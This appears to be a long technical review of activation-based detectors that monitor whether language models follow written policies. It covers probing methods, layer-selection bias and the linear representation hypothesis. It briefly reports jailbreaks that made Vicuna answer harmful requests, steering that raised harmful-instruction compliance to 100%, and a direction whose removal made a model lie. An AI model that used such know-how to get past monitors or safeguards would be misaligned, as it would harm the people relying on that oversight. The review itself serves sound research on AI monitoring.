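# Do language models linearly encode whether they are complying? The evidence, and what it supports

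## The claim and the terms it uses

Companies that use large language models as support agents or document drafters usually give them written policies on what the model may promise a customer, what it must keep private, and when it must hand over to a person. Someone then has to check whether the model follows them. One common method is to have a second language model read the conversation and assess whether the first complied. Another is to use a guard model, which is trained to flag unsafe or policy-violating text. A third approach uses the numbers inside a model as it processes the conversation. This takes little extra computation, because the model produces those numbers anyway and a few arithmetic operations turn them into a score.

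*Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs* (Rachmil, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) proposes a detector of this third kind. They posted the paper in December 2025 and have since revised it. The revised abstract bases the method on prior evidence that "decision-relevant information is encoded within" a model's internal representations. On this reasoning, if the information is already there, a detector only has to expose it, and nobody needs to train a classifier.

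The paper cites three works as prior evidence, by Zou and colleagues (2023), Orgad and colleagues (2024) and Gekhman and colleagues (2025), and describes their findings in two ways. The introduction says they found information about the correctness of a model's output. The related work section says they found information about task adherence and constraint satisfaction, and infers that activations also reflect policy compliance. Correctness, task adherence and policy compliance are different properties, so what the evidence supports depends largely on which of them the experiments measured.

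### Activations, probes and directions

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer uses that vector and the vectors of earlier tokens to compute a result, which it adds to the token's vector. The running total is called the residual stream. In this report, an activation is the vector a model holds for one token at one layer, usually read from the residual stream.

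*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) mainly tests Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model with 16 layers, in which each activation is a vector of 2,048 numbers. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per activation. Compliance detectors often use the activation of the last token, because each activation in these models can reflect only its own token and the ones before it, so only the last can reflect the whole conversation.

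A list of 2,048 numbers is also a point in a space of 2,048 dimensions, and most of the literature uses this geometric picture. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains the linear representation hypothesis as the idea that features correspond to directions in that space. An input has a coordinate, or projection, along each direction. If one direction corresponded to "this text is in French", the projection along it would measure how French the text is.

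Researchers usually look for such a feature with a probe. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes a probe, in the term's narrow and common sense, as a classifier that maps a representation X to a property Y. A linear probe compares a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates with a threshold. Researchers normally find the weights by gradient descent, making many small adjustments that each reduce the error on labelled examples.

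The difference-of-means direction supplies the weights without any adjustments. Take the mean activation of the compliant examples, $\bar a^{+}$, subtract the mean activation of the violating ones, $\bar a^{-}$, and scale the result to length one:

$$\hat d = \frac{\bar a^{+} - \bar a^{-}}{\lVert \bar a^{+} - \bar a^{-} \rVert}, \qquad s(x) = \langle a(x), \hat d \rangle$$

The score $s(x)$ of a new text is the projection of its activation onto $\hat d$, computed by multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding the products.

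Suppose a model's activations had only two numbers. Two compliant examples lie at (5, 3) and (7, 5), so their mean is (6, 4). Two violating examples lie at (2, 1) and (4, −1), so their mean is (3, 0). The difference between the means is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the direction is (0.6, 0.8). The compliant mean projects to 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 4 = 6.8 and the violating mean to 1.8. A natural threshold is the midpoint, 4.3. A new case at (5, 1) scores 3.8, which is below the threshold, so the detector flags it. Sadhu and colleagues point out that this procedure is equivalent to classifying each case by which mean is nearer. A high score here means compliance, but in other detectors it means violation.

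A detector still needs labelled examples, which form the calibration set. It uses them to compute the means, choose the layer to read from and set a threshold. Sadhu and colleagues split the examples of each regulatory domain into 40% to compute the direction, 20% to pick the layer, 20% to set the threshold and 20% for the final test. "Training-free" therefore has a limited meaning. Rachmil and colleagues define it as working without gradient-based optimization, fine-tuning or changes to the model's parameters, and they state that their method uses a small labelled set to choose the layer and the threshold.

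This literature repeatedly uses two measures of success, AUROC and F1. AUROC is the chance that the detector ranks a random violating case as more suspicious than a random compliant one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. F1 is calculated at one particular threshold for flagging cases, as the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged cases that are violations) and recall (the share of violations that the detector flags).

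In six test cases from the toy model, the compliant ones score 7.0, 5.2 and 3.5, and the violating ones score 4.6, 3.0 and 1.4. The compliant case scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of a compliant and a violating case, which gives an AUROC of 0.89. With a threshold of 4.3, the detector flags the three cases that score below it. Two are violations, and it misses the third violation, so F1 is 0.67. Raising the threshold to 5.0 increases F1 to 0.86 but does not change the AUROC. F1 also has no fixed value for guessing. When half the cases are violations, a detector that flags everything gets 0.67. Since Rachmil and colleagues lead with F1 and Sadhu and colleagues with AUROC, their headline figures cannot be compared directly.

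### Three things called compliance

In these papers, "compliance" refers to at least three behaviours. Rachmil and colleagues reprint a dialogue that shows how they differ. It comes from DynaBench, a benchmark that pairs conversations with written policies.

The policy has three rules. One forbids emojis, and another concerns electrical safety. The third requires the agent to grant any requested discount of up to 15% and refuse anything larger. A customer of a landscaping firm asks for a price on five acres, is quoted $10,005, and asks to pay $8,504 instead. The agent apologizes and says the price is final, and the customer leaves. The benchmark labels the conversation a violation because the customer asked for a discount of about 15%, which the agent should have granted.

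(To the cent, 15% off would be $8,504.25, so the customer asked for 25 cents too much, and a literal reader could defend the agent. At $8,505 nobody could. Below, the request counts as one for 15%, as the benchmark's label has it.)

Complying with a request means doing what the user asks instead of refusing. The agent did not comply in this sense. Instruction following means meeting constraints stated in a prompt, such as a length or a format. On the emoji rule the agent did well, and a short program could verify it. Rule adherence means behaving as a stated policy or law requires in the case at hand, and here the agent failed, although it was polite and nothing in the exchange was harmful. Varying the size of the discount and the agent's answer shows how loosely refusal and violation hang together:

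| Customer asks for | Agent | Complies with the request | Adheres to the discount rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | agrees | yes | yes |
| 15% | declines | no | no |
| 30% | agrees | yes | no |
| 30% | declines | no | yes |

The agent's answer settles the third column on its own. For the fourth one needs the answer, the amount and the rule together.

Researchers do mix these senses. To explain why their detector works, Rachmil and colleagues cite SORRY-Bench, which tests how readily models comply with unsafe instructions. Refusing is the right response on that benchmark, but it is what the model does wrong in the landscaping dialogue. Sadhu and colleagues keep two of the senses separate. They treat IFEval, a benchmark whose constraints a program can check, as a measure of format compliance, and note that no such check exists for regulatory compliance.

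### The argument in five premises

Rachmil and colleagues do not set out their reasoning step by step. The following reconstruction covers their detector and related ones.

1. Activations carry the property: some function of them separates compliant from violating cases that played no part in building it.
2. A linear function is enough.
3. The information bears on the model's decision about what to do.
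4. The property is compliance, in the sense of rule adherence, and no mere correlate of it.
5. The geometry is regular enough for a few labelled examples to locate the property.

Conclusion: classifying compliance needs no training.

A detector could sort conversations accurately even if the model never used the information, so accuracy alone does not show that the information is "decision-relevant". High accuracy on one benchmark also does not prove that the detector tracks the rule if the violations in that benchmark also sound bad. Each of the five premises needs separate evidence, and different findings would refute each one.

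**Activations carry the property.** This would be false if even a flexible classifier, with plenty of labelled data and a free choice of layer, did no better than chance on new cases. Hardly anyone expects that, because the model computes its activations from the text, and a strong enough classifier could recover much of the text from them and then work out compliance. A more demanding version is that the activation $a(x)$ provides information about the label $Y$ beyond what the surface of the text $S(x)$ (its vocabulary, sentiment and length) provides. Sadhu and colleagues write this as $I(a(x); Y \mid S(x)) > 0$. It would be false if a classifier using only surface features did as well as any classifier that also used the activations.

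**A linear function is enough.** The discount table shows how this can fail. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is +1 if the request is within the limit and −1 if it is above, and the second is +1 if the agent agrees and −1 if it declines. The adherent cases then lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the violating ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes have mean (0, 0), so the difference of means gives no direction, and no straight line separates them. The product of the coordinates is 1 for adherent cases and −1 for violating ones, so a linear probe would succeed if an earlier layer had stored that product as a third coordinate. The claim that rule adherence is linearly encoded therefore implies that the model has already combined rule and conduct by the layer in question. The premise would be false if flexible probes could read the property on unseen cases but linear probes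 could not do so at any layer.

The general form of this premise is the linear representation hypothesis, a term people use in several ways. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalizes it by giving each concept its own vector and treating the hidden state as the sum of those vectors. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) lists different forms of evidence for it, including the success of linear probes and constant offsets between paired words, where "men" minus "women" roughly equals "king" minus "queen". *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that it is a family of hypotheses. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) cautions that linearly readable information can still be spread over several directions. A single direction may then capture only part of it. This is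 less of a problem for Rachmil and colleagues, who score a case by its distance from the compliant examples rather than by a weighted sum, than for a difference-of-means detector, which relies on a single direction.

**The information bears on the decision.** A probe can find a property that the model never uses. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) makes this point in its review of earlier work. It also describes a test by Elazar and colleagues, which finds the direction with a linear probe, removes it from the activations, and measures how the model's performance changes. If performance didn't change, that would be strong evidence against the premise, at least for that direction. *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces* (2026) suggests that later layers may have easier access to linearly encoded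 properties, which may therefore influence behaviour more than other information does. This is still a conjecture, but the removal test can check it. Rachmil and colleagues also allow the activations to come from a surrogate, a second model that processes the conversation in place of the one that held it. The surrogate's activations played no part in the agent's refusal to give a discount, whatever information they contain.

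**The property is compliance.** In the landscaping dialogue, an activation might instead register a curt answer or a disappointed customer, and either would predict the label in a benchmark full of such conversations. Changing the rule while keeping the conversation fixed can separate these from compliance. If the permitted discount drops from 15% to 10%, the same refusal becomes correct, so a score that measures adherence has to cross the threshold. *Verdict Without the Rule* (Sadhu, Sengupta et al., 2026) uses a general version of this test. It deletes the rule, replaces it with one from another domain, or changes its "must" to "must not", and records whether the verdict and the score change. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) starts from the parallel observation about safety that the same request, with the same topic and wording, can be harmful or harmless depending on context.

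If the score hardly changes in such a test, that is evidence against the premise for the direction tested, but weaker evidence about the model as a whole. The rule may have affected another direction, another layer, or the tokens of the rule itself, as Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge. The verdict may also stay the same after the rule is deleted because the case is easy. For example, a firm that sells patients' records looks guilty even when no rule is stated.

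**A few examples suffice.** Rachmil and colleagues state this premise as the hypothesis that compliant responses form a consistent region of activation space and violations deviate from it. Success on the calibration examples is almost no evidence for it, because in a space of 2,048 dimensions a flat boundary can split twenty points in general position in any way, even by random labels. The premise has to be tested on new cases. It would fail if two small calibration sets from the same domain gave directions that ranked new cases differently, or if accuracy on new cases stayed poor until there were thousands of labelled examples. With that many examples, the calibration set would effectively be a training set, and the saving over an ordinary classifier would be gone.

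## What it takes to show that a property is linearly encoded

A model calculates its activations from the text it is given. With the model fixed, the same conversation always gives the same numbers, so an activation cannot reveal anything about the conversation that a capable enough reader could not get from the conversation itself. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, proved this for grammatical properties such as parts of speech. They measure how much a representation $R$ reveals about a property $T$ by mutual information:

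$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the property, in bits, before seeing $R$, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterward. The model calculates $R$ from the sentence $S$, and by the data-processing inequality this calculation cannot add information about $T$, so $I(T;R) \le I(T;S)$.

They argue that the vectors produced by BERT, an early language model, contain as much information as the sentence itself. If no two sentences ever produce the same vectors, one could in principle recover the sentence from them. This assumption is mild, although it ignores the limited precision of real computers. The proof doesn't depend on what BERT learned, so it would work equally well for a network with random weights. By the same standard, an encrypted transcript encodes the original text, because anyone with the key can recover it. So if "encoded" only means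 that the information is present, the claim that models encode compliance is close to trivial. If a careful lawyer could tell from the transcript that the agent broke the rule, the activations almost certainly contain that fact too.

A probe gives evidence about how easily information can be extracted from a model's activations. If a weighted sum of activation coordinates predicts compliance on new cases, then a very simple calculation can get from the activations what would take careful work to get from the transcript. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the field needs a formal definition of "ease of extraction".

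A probe's success is stronger evidence than its failure. When half the cases are violations, the initial uncertainty about the label is 1 bit. If a probe's predictions on new cases reduce that to 0.4 bits on average, the activations carry at least 0.6 bits about the label. If another probe leaves the full 1 bit, the probe may just be bad. Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend using the most accurate probe available, however complex. That is sensible for estimating how much information there is, but a training-free detector relies on the stronger claim that a simple method can read the label from the activations.

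A probe may be unable to predict what a model will do next, because language models usually choose each token at random, according to probabilities they have calculated. Suppose the landscaping agent agrees to the discount in 70% of runs. Just before it starts its answer, its activations are the same in every run. They determine the 70% probability but not which runs will end in agreement, so the best prediction a probe can make from them is right 70% of the time. Once the agent has written "I'm sorry", both its later activations and the text reflect the choice.

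However, the 70% depends on the model's weights, so someone who has only the text cannot calculate it. The inequality treats the model as fixed and known. If researchers pool activations from several models, the activations can also show which model is answering, and so carry information about its answer that the prompt does not contain.

### Why a perfect split can mean nothing

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 4,096 numbers per activation. Under Sadhu and colleagues' split, a domain with 100 pairs of texts would supply 80 texts for computing a direction. To split them perfectly, it is enough for a linear probe to find weights $w$ and an offset $b$ such that

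$$w \cdot a_i + b = y_i, \qquad i = 1, \ldots, 80,$$

where $y_i$ is +1 for a compliant text and −1 for a violating one. This is a system of 80 equations with 4,097 unknowns. It has a solution for any labels at all, as long as the points are affinely independent, meaning that no point lies in the flat surface through the others. (Three points are affinely independent if they don't lie on one line.) With so many more dimensions than points, this condition is easy to meet.

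There are $2^{80}$ ways to assign binary labels to 80 texts, and for each one there is a linear probe that makes no errors. Even if the labels came from coin tosses, or from whether the customer's surname has an even number of letters, a probe could reach 100% accuracy on the examples used to fit it.

Computing the difference of means involves no optimization, but it can fit random labels too. With 40 texts in each class, each text contributes a fortieth of its class mean and so shifts the direction slightly towards itself. If the 4,096 coordinates were independent noise, each text would land about $\sqrt{4096/80} \approx 7$ standard deviations on its own side of the midpoint. The effect is weaker in real activations, which vary more along some directions than others, but accuracy still counts as evidence only on texts that were not used to compute the direction.

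Comparisons between models have the same problem. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* cites a result by Kornblith and colleagues about similarity measures that don't change under invertible linear transformations of the activations. When activations have at least as many coordinates as there are sampled inputs, and the activation matrices have full rank, such a measure gives every pair of models the same score.

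A probe may do well on new cases by memorizing words they share with the old ones. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. In a part-of-speech experiment, their control task gives each word a fixed random tag, so "dog" might always have tag 7. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe that gets them right in new sentences must have memorized words. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

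Suppose one probe gets 97% on the real task and 92% on the control, while a simpler one gets 95% and 70%. The simpler probe is less accurate, but its selectivity is 25 points instead of 5, so its accuracy is better evidence about the representation. A control task for compliance could assign each company name a random verdict and test whether the probe predicts that verdict in new conversations about the same companies.

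Hewitt and Liang ask whether an accurate probe shows that the representation encodes linguistic structure or has simply learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues argue that there is no difference in terms of information. They still want a baseline, so they compare BERT's vectors, which reflect the whole sentence, with vectors that depend only on the word itself. They estimated that BERT's vectors carried more information about parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. For dependency labels, which describe a word's grammatical relation to another word, BERT did better in every language they analysed, but its advantage was at most 12%.

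Yonatan Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2022) also treats controls and the choice of classifier as open problems. The lexical baseline is the counterpart of the word-only comparison for compliance data.

### How the choice of layer leaks the labels

Choosing where in the model to apply a detector can inflate its AUROC even on held-out test cases, and Sadhu and colleagues measured this effect. Their detector uses one of 17 positions in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the 16 layers and the embedding that enters the first of them, whichever has the highest AUROC on a separate slice of labelled examples. To isolate the effect of this choice, they replaced the compliance direction with 200 random ones and kept the rest of the procedure the same. The random directions averaged an AUROC of 0.7135 on the test cases, where one would expect 0.5 from directions chosen without regard to compliance. Random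 directions that got the larger search used for the refusal direction averaged 0.7747.

To see how this can happen, take a simplified example in which compliant and violating cases differ in their activations at every layer. A random direction is equally likely to lean slightly towards that difference, with an AUROC of, say, 0.65, or slightly away from it, with an AUROC of 0.35. At a single layer, the average is 0.5. If we choose the better of two layers that lean independently, at least one leans towards the difference three times out of four, and the average rises to 0.75 × 0.65 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.575. With 17 layers, at least one almost always does, so the average is close to 0.65. Real layers resemble one another, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism.

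Choosing the layer uses the labels. This helps on new cases too, because the random direction's lean toward the difference between the class means is a real feature of the geometry, not an accident of the validation sample. A random direction in 2,048 dimensions typically has a cosine of only about 0.02 with any given direction, but this can still matter because the ordinary scatter of cases along a random direction is small for the same reason. The separation depends on how far apart the class means are compared with the total scatter.

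If the two classes did not differ, the search would pick up noise and the test score would fall back to 0.5. A selection null of 0.71 therefore suggests that the two classes differ a good deal in this model's activations, though it doesn't show in what respect. It also means that a score of 0.7 on unseen cases is no evidence that the direction under test is special, since a random one scores just as high.

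Sadhu and colleagues repeated the measurement on true and false statements collected by Azaria and Mitchell, and on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. Random directions scored between 0.50 and 0.65 when the layer was selected for each direction, and between 0.49 and 0.51 when it was not. On one topic, selecting the layer barely raised the scores. Researchers therefore can't subtract a standard correction, and each study has to measure how well random directions score under its own search.

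More data does not remove the problem either. A flat line fits the measured inflation better than the predicted decline with the square root of the number of pairs. The inflation levelled off at about 0.09, and on SST-2 the random directions still scored 0.586 with 2,000 pairs. The two-layer example suggests that this happens because more validation data makes the search better at finding the favourable layer.

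The result can depend heavily on how the layer is chosen. Contrast-consistent search, a method for finding a direction without labels, scored 0.917 on the compliance data when labelled examples were used to choose the layer, but only 0.69 when the layer was chosen without labels. It would therefore be misleading to call the 0.917 an unsupervised result. Averages can also hide domains that fail the comparison with the null. When Sadhu and colleagues averaged activations over all tokens instead of taking the last one, the mean AUROC was 0.853, but the scores in nine of the 20 domains were within the null range.

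Their main detector reads the last token and scores 0.952, well above its null of 0.714. They warn against ranking methods by these margins, because a method that searches less has a lower null. A bag-of-words classifier, for example, has no layers to choose from, so its null is 0.5. They note that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for linear probes for strategic deception, with neither a random-direction control nor a lexical baseline. Scores that high would clear every null measured so far, so the missing control matters more for the many results between 0.6 and 0.8.

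### Three versions of "linear"

Suppose a property passes all these tests. It is still unclear what it means to say that the model represents it linearly. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, set out to make the phrase precise. Their slides list three meanings:

- **Differences (subspace).** Pairs of words that differ only in one concept, such as gender, differ by roughly parallel vectors.
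- **Probes (measurement).** A linear probe predicts the concept.
- **Steering (intervention).** Adding a vector changes the concept in the output. Adding the male-to-female vector to the activation for "He is the" should make "queen" more likely than "king".

The same direction need not do all three jobs. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The second is the tone of the conversation, +3 for warm and −3 for cold, and the first is the tone plus the verdict, where the verdict is +1 for compliant and −1 for violating. The four possible cases are then:

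| Verdict | Tone | Activation | First coordinate | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| compliant | warm | (4, 3) | 4 | 1 |
| compliant | cold | (−2, −3) | −2 | 1 |
| violating | warm | (2, 3) | 2 | −1 |
| violating | cold | (−4, −3) | −4 | −1 |

The class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the difference-of-means direction is (1, 0), and a detector using it scores each case by its first coordinate. This detector ranks the compliant case higher in three of the four pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. A probe with weights (1, −1) cancels the effect of tone and gets every case right.

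For steering, the difference of means is the better choice. Adding (2, 0) to a violating activation gives exactly the compliant activation with the same tone. Adding (1, −1) also changes the verdict that the probe reads, but it lowers the tone by 1. A vector that works well for changing a property can therefore be poor for detecting it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* makes this point more generally. Probe weights and steering vectors are lists of the same length, but they behave differently under a change of coordinates, so treating them as one direction requires an extra assumption about geometry.

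### Why training does not fix distances and angles

The model's training objective does not supply a geometry that would make that assumption harmless. At the final layer, the model takes the dot product of the activation with a vector for each possible next token, and the softmax function turns the results into probabilities. The objective depends only on these probabilities, so the final activation affects it only through the dot products.

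Suppose two final activations, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are at right angles. Their dot products with the token vector (3, 2) are 5 and 1. If we multiply the first coordinate of every activation by 3 and divide the first coordinate of every token vector by 3, the activations become (3, 1) and (3, −1), the token vector becomes (1, 2), and the dot products are still 5 and 1. The model makes the same predictions, but the angle between the activations has shrunk from 90 degrees to about 37. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) shows more generally that we can apply any invertible matrix to the activations without changing the predictions, provided we also transform the token vectors to preserve the dot products. Adding the same vector to every token vector also leaves the predictions unchanged.

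This affects any detector that relies on ordinary distance or projection. In the tone example, we could replace each activation's first coordinate with the first minus the second, and keep the second as it is. This loses no information, but the difference-of-means detector would then read the verdict directly, and its AUROC would rise from 0.75 to 1 with the same recipe and the same cases.

In their poster, *Linear Representation Hypothesis & Geometry of LLMs*, Park and colleagues respond by replacing the ordinary dot product with a causal inner product, under which two concepts are at right angles whenever they are causally separable. Roughly, two concepts are causally separable if either can vary without the other, as a word's language can change from English to French without changing its gender. This inner product unifies the three versions of the hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation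 Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that experiments on LLaMA-2 7B found evidence of linear representations for gender, translation and pairs of countries and capitals, among other concepts. The same experiments did not find a linear representation of the relation between parts and wholes.

Right angles between directions are weaker evidence than they look, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a typical cosine of 1/64, which puts them within about a degree of perpendicular. Golechha and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that the orthogonality reported in this line of work appears almost everywhere, including where it should not. Their objection does not affect the algebra of the causal inner product, but it weakens the claim that the resulting right angles reveal something the model has learned.

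The stretching argument and the causal inner product both concern the final layer. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* shows that the allowed changes of coordinates depend on which part of the model one reads. Inside the attention mechanism, for instance, one can transform the query and key vectors without changing the model's output or the residual stream.

### Why linear structure might arise

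Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, offer an explanation of why next-token prediction produces linear structure. They assume that a set of yes-or-no concepts underlies every text, and that a context settles some of these concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word is royal but leaves its gender open until the next token, "king" or "queen", determines it.

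Write $f$ for the vector of the context and $g$ for the vector of a token. Because of the softmax, the logarithm of the odds of "queen" against "king" is

$$f \cdot \big(g(\text{queen}) - g(\text{king})\big).$$

Suppose the model has learned the same odds of female against male in every context that leaves gender open, whichever pair of words is being compared. The expression then has the same value for "woman" and "man" as for "queen" and "king" in all those contexts. The two difference vectors therefore can't differ along any direction that the contexts span, so they are parallel within that part of the space. This argument needs no assumption about the network's architecture, but it does require the odds to match. They match if the concepts are independent, which concepts in real text often aren't.

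Their other argument drops that condition and relies on how gradient descent behaves during training. When a context settles the gender, the ideal probability of a word of the wrong gender is zero. Softmax never gives exactly zero, so gradient descent keeps pushing the dot products further apart. Earlier work showed that in such a problem the weights settle into the direction that separates the two classes by the widest margin. The contexts are the same for every word pair that differs in gender, so the difference between the two words' vectors ends up pointing the same way for every pair. Jiang and colleagues proved this for a simplified loss with the context vectors held fixed. They also found linear structure in simulations based on their model, and confirmed some of its predictions in LLaMA-2.

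The theory makes linear representations of gender or language less surprising, but it gives little reason to expect one of rule adherence, because it assumes that every concept can be identified from the next token. The word "queen" indicates gender, but no single word after a finished conversation shows whether the agent applied the discount rule correctly. A model might still compute this because it helps predict what the customer says next, but that would be a finding about the particular model that the theorems don't predict.

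Lee and colleagues also point out that the theorems cover only the last layer, while most experiments find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. In one study that included truthfulness and refusal, probing and steering a 28-layer model worked best at layer 15. Nobody has yet explained this pattern. Support for compliance detectors that read from a middle layer therefore comes from the experiments, not from these proofs.

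The experiments also show that a probe's accuracy can depend on how the property is defined. Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on a small model that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. The probes were only 62–75% accurate at telling whether a square held a black or a white piece, but reached 99% at telling whether it held a piece of the player about to move or of the opponent. The colour follows from the owner and whose turn it is, but a weighted sum cannot combine those two facts to give the colour. Combining the size of a discount with the agent's answer is the same kind of step.

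Frequency in the training data may matter too. According to the survey, Merullo and colleagues found linear relations between subjects and objects that often occur together in the training text, such as countries and their capitals, but not for rarer pairings such as companies and their chief executives. If this pattern extends to policies, widely discussed laws would be more likely to be linearly encoded than one landscaping firm's discount rule. This is only a guess, because Merullo and colleagues tested factual relations.

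### Circular features and a family of claims

Some concepts do not lie along a single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in order around a circle. Describing that circle takes two coordinates, because no single direction preserves the order of the days. If the days are evenly spaced, Tuesday and Sunday get the same score along the line through Monday and the centre. Tilting the line slightly towards Tuesday gives every day its own score, but the order becomes Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday.

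This counts against the claim that every feature is one direction, but not against linear probes as such. A straight line can separate Saturday and Sunday from the other days because they are neighbours on the circle, but it cannot separate Monday and Thursday, which are not. If a firm allowed discounts only on Mondays and Thursdays, a linear probe could not detect that condition from the circle, even though the model represents the day. A later layer would first have to compute whether discounts were allowed that day.

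Lee and colleagues list other shapes that researchers have found, including spirals for numbers in addition problems and concentric layers for word position in an older type of network. They use Smith's distinction between a strong and a weak hypothesis to explain what such findings refute. The strong hypothesis is that networks represent all features as directions, so a single circular feature refutes it. The weak hypothesis is only that networks represent some features this way. No counterexample can refute it, because a defender can always reply that the feature was not one of those.

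Many papers nonetheless rely on the weak version to justify using linear methods. By the survey's count, two new papers used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022, and 447 did in 2025. Lee and colleagues warn that citing results about other features and other layers can make a method look justified when it isn't. This warning applies to compliance detection, because finding that gender is linear at the last layer of LLaMA-2 hardly supports the claim that rule adherence is linear at the middle layer of another model.

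*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* describes a related problem within single studies, where a claim can become stronger from one step to the next without the researchers noticing. Estimating a difference of means requires no notion of angle, but comparing it with another vector by cosine does, and stating the size of a steering vector requires a fixed scale. The paper proposes that researchers state what kind of object the feature is, how they obtain it, and which changes of coordinates would leave the conclusion intact.

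Lee and colleagues' remedy is easier to apply to a detector. They ask researchers to fix the model, the place where they read the activation $a(x)$, the property $y(x)$, the distribution $D$ of texts, a loss $\ell$ that measures errors, and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The property is linearly represented there if some weights $W$ and offset $b$ satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\ell\big(W a(x) + b,\; y(x)\big)\big] \le \varepsilon.$$

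Whether the model uses the representation is a separate claim in their scheme, and it requires an intervention.

For the landscaping firm, the claim might be that a weighted sum of the last token's activation at layer 9 of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct misclassifies compliance with the discount rule in at most 5% of the firm's conversations. This is falsifiable. Even if the claim held, the tolerance would have to be below the error rates of both the lexical baseline and the selection null for the result to be evidence about the activations in particular. A second firm with a different discount rule changes both $y$ and $D$, so the claim has to be tested again.

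## The evidence from truthfulness, errors and hidden knowledge

The three works that Rachmil and colleagues cite each study a different property. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) covers broad concepts such as truthfulness and harmfulness. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) predicts whether a model has answered a question correctly. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) ranks possible answers to factual questions. All three teams could read their property from the activations of unseen cases, but none labelled a model's behaviour by whether it followed a stated policy.

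### Truthfulness, honesty and harmfulness

Zou and colleagues call their method linear artificial tomography. They use a template to ask the model how much of a concept each text contains, and they record the activation of the last token. They pair up the texts, subtract one activation from the other in each pair, and use principal component analysis to find the direction along which these differences vary most. A text's score is its projection on that direction. They need no labels to find the direction, but they use a few labelled examples to choose the layer and to determine which end of the direction means "true". Between 5 and 128 texts are usually enough.

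"Representation Engineering" tests truthfulness mainly on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice benchmark whose questions invite common misconceptions. When three sizes of LLaMA-2-Chat pick the answer they give the highest probability, they are right 32.3% of the time on average. Picking the answer whose activations have the highest projection onto a truthfulness direction raises this to between 56.8% and 60.7%, depending on which texts were used to find the direction. But asking the model how truthful each answer is gives 47.2%, so about half of the improvement needs no access to activations. For the 13B model, asking scored 50.3%, slightly higher than one of the three directions.

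For honesty, Zou and colleagues gave Azaria and Mitchell's true statements to a model under two prompts, one telling it to be honest and the other dishonest. The resulting direction distinguished the two conditions in over 90% of held-out examples. The examples were labelled by the instruction in the prompt, so a direction that encoded only the instruction would score just as well. They also compared two scenarios in which the model had a reason to lie but no instruction to do so, and found more dishonest activity along the direction in the one where it lied. Subtracting the direction also made the model lie. This shows that the direction influences the output, though a stored "be dishonest" instruction would influence it too.

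Zou and colleagues' harmfulness experiment comes closest to testing compliance. They found a direction in Vicuna-13B from 64 harmful and 64 ordinary requests, and it classified new requests with over 90% accuracy. They then added jailbreaks, which are text designed to get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. One phrase worked about half the time, and a string of nonsense worked the vast majority of the time. Accuracy stayed above 90% throughout. They conclude that the model still represents such requests as harmful when it complies with them. This also means that the direction tracks the request rather than the model's conduct, since the classifications held when the model switched from refusing to answering.

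In another experiment, adding a happiness direction to LLaMA-2-Chat-13B raised what the paper calls the "compliance rate" on 500 harmful instructions from 0% to 100%. This rate measures compliance with the request, and most company policies would count every one of those answers as a violation.

Zou and colleagues write that reading a model's internal activity establishes only a correlation, and that stronger conclusions require changing or removing that activity. When they compared ways of finding a direction for how desirable a situation is, logistic regression gave the most accurate direction, but strengthening or suppressing that direction barely changed what the model wrote. Their immorality detector also responded to the words "use the gun" in a harmless output, which they take as a sign that it may not reliably track intent.

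### Errors in a model's own answers

Orgad and colleagues had Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, answer questions from ten datasets, including trivia, mathematics, common-sense reasoning and the sentiment of film reviews. They marked each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the known answer, and left out refusals. They then used a linear probe to predict from a single activation whether the answer was right.

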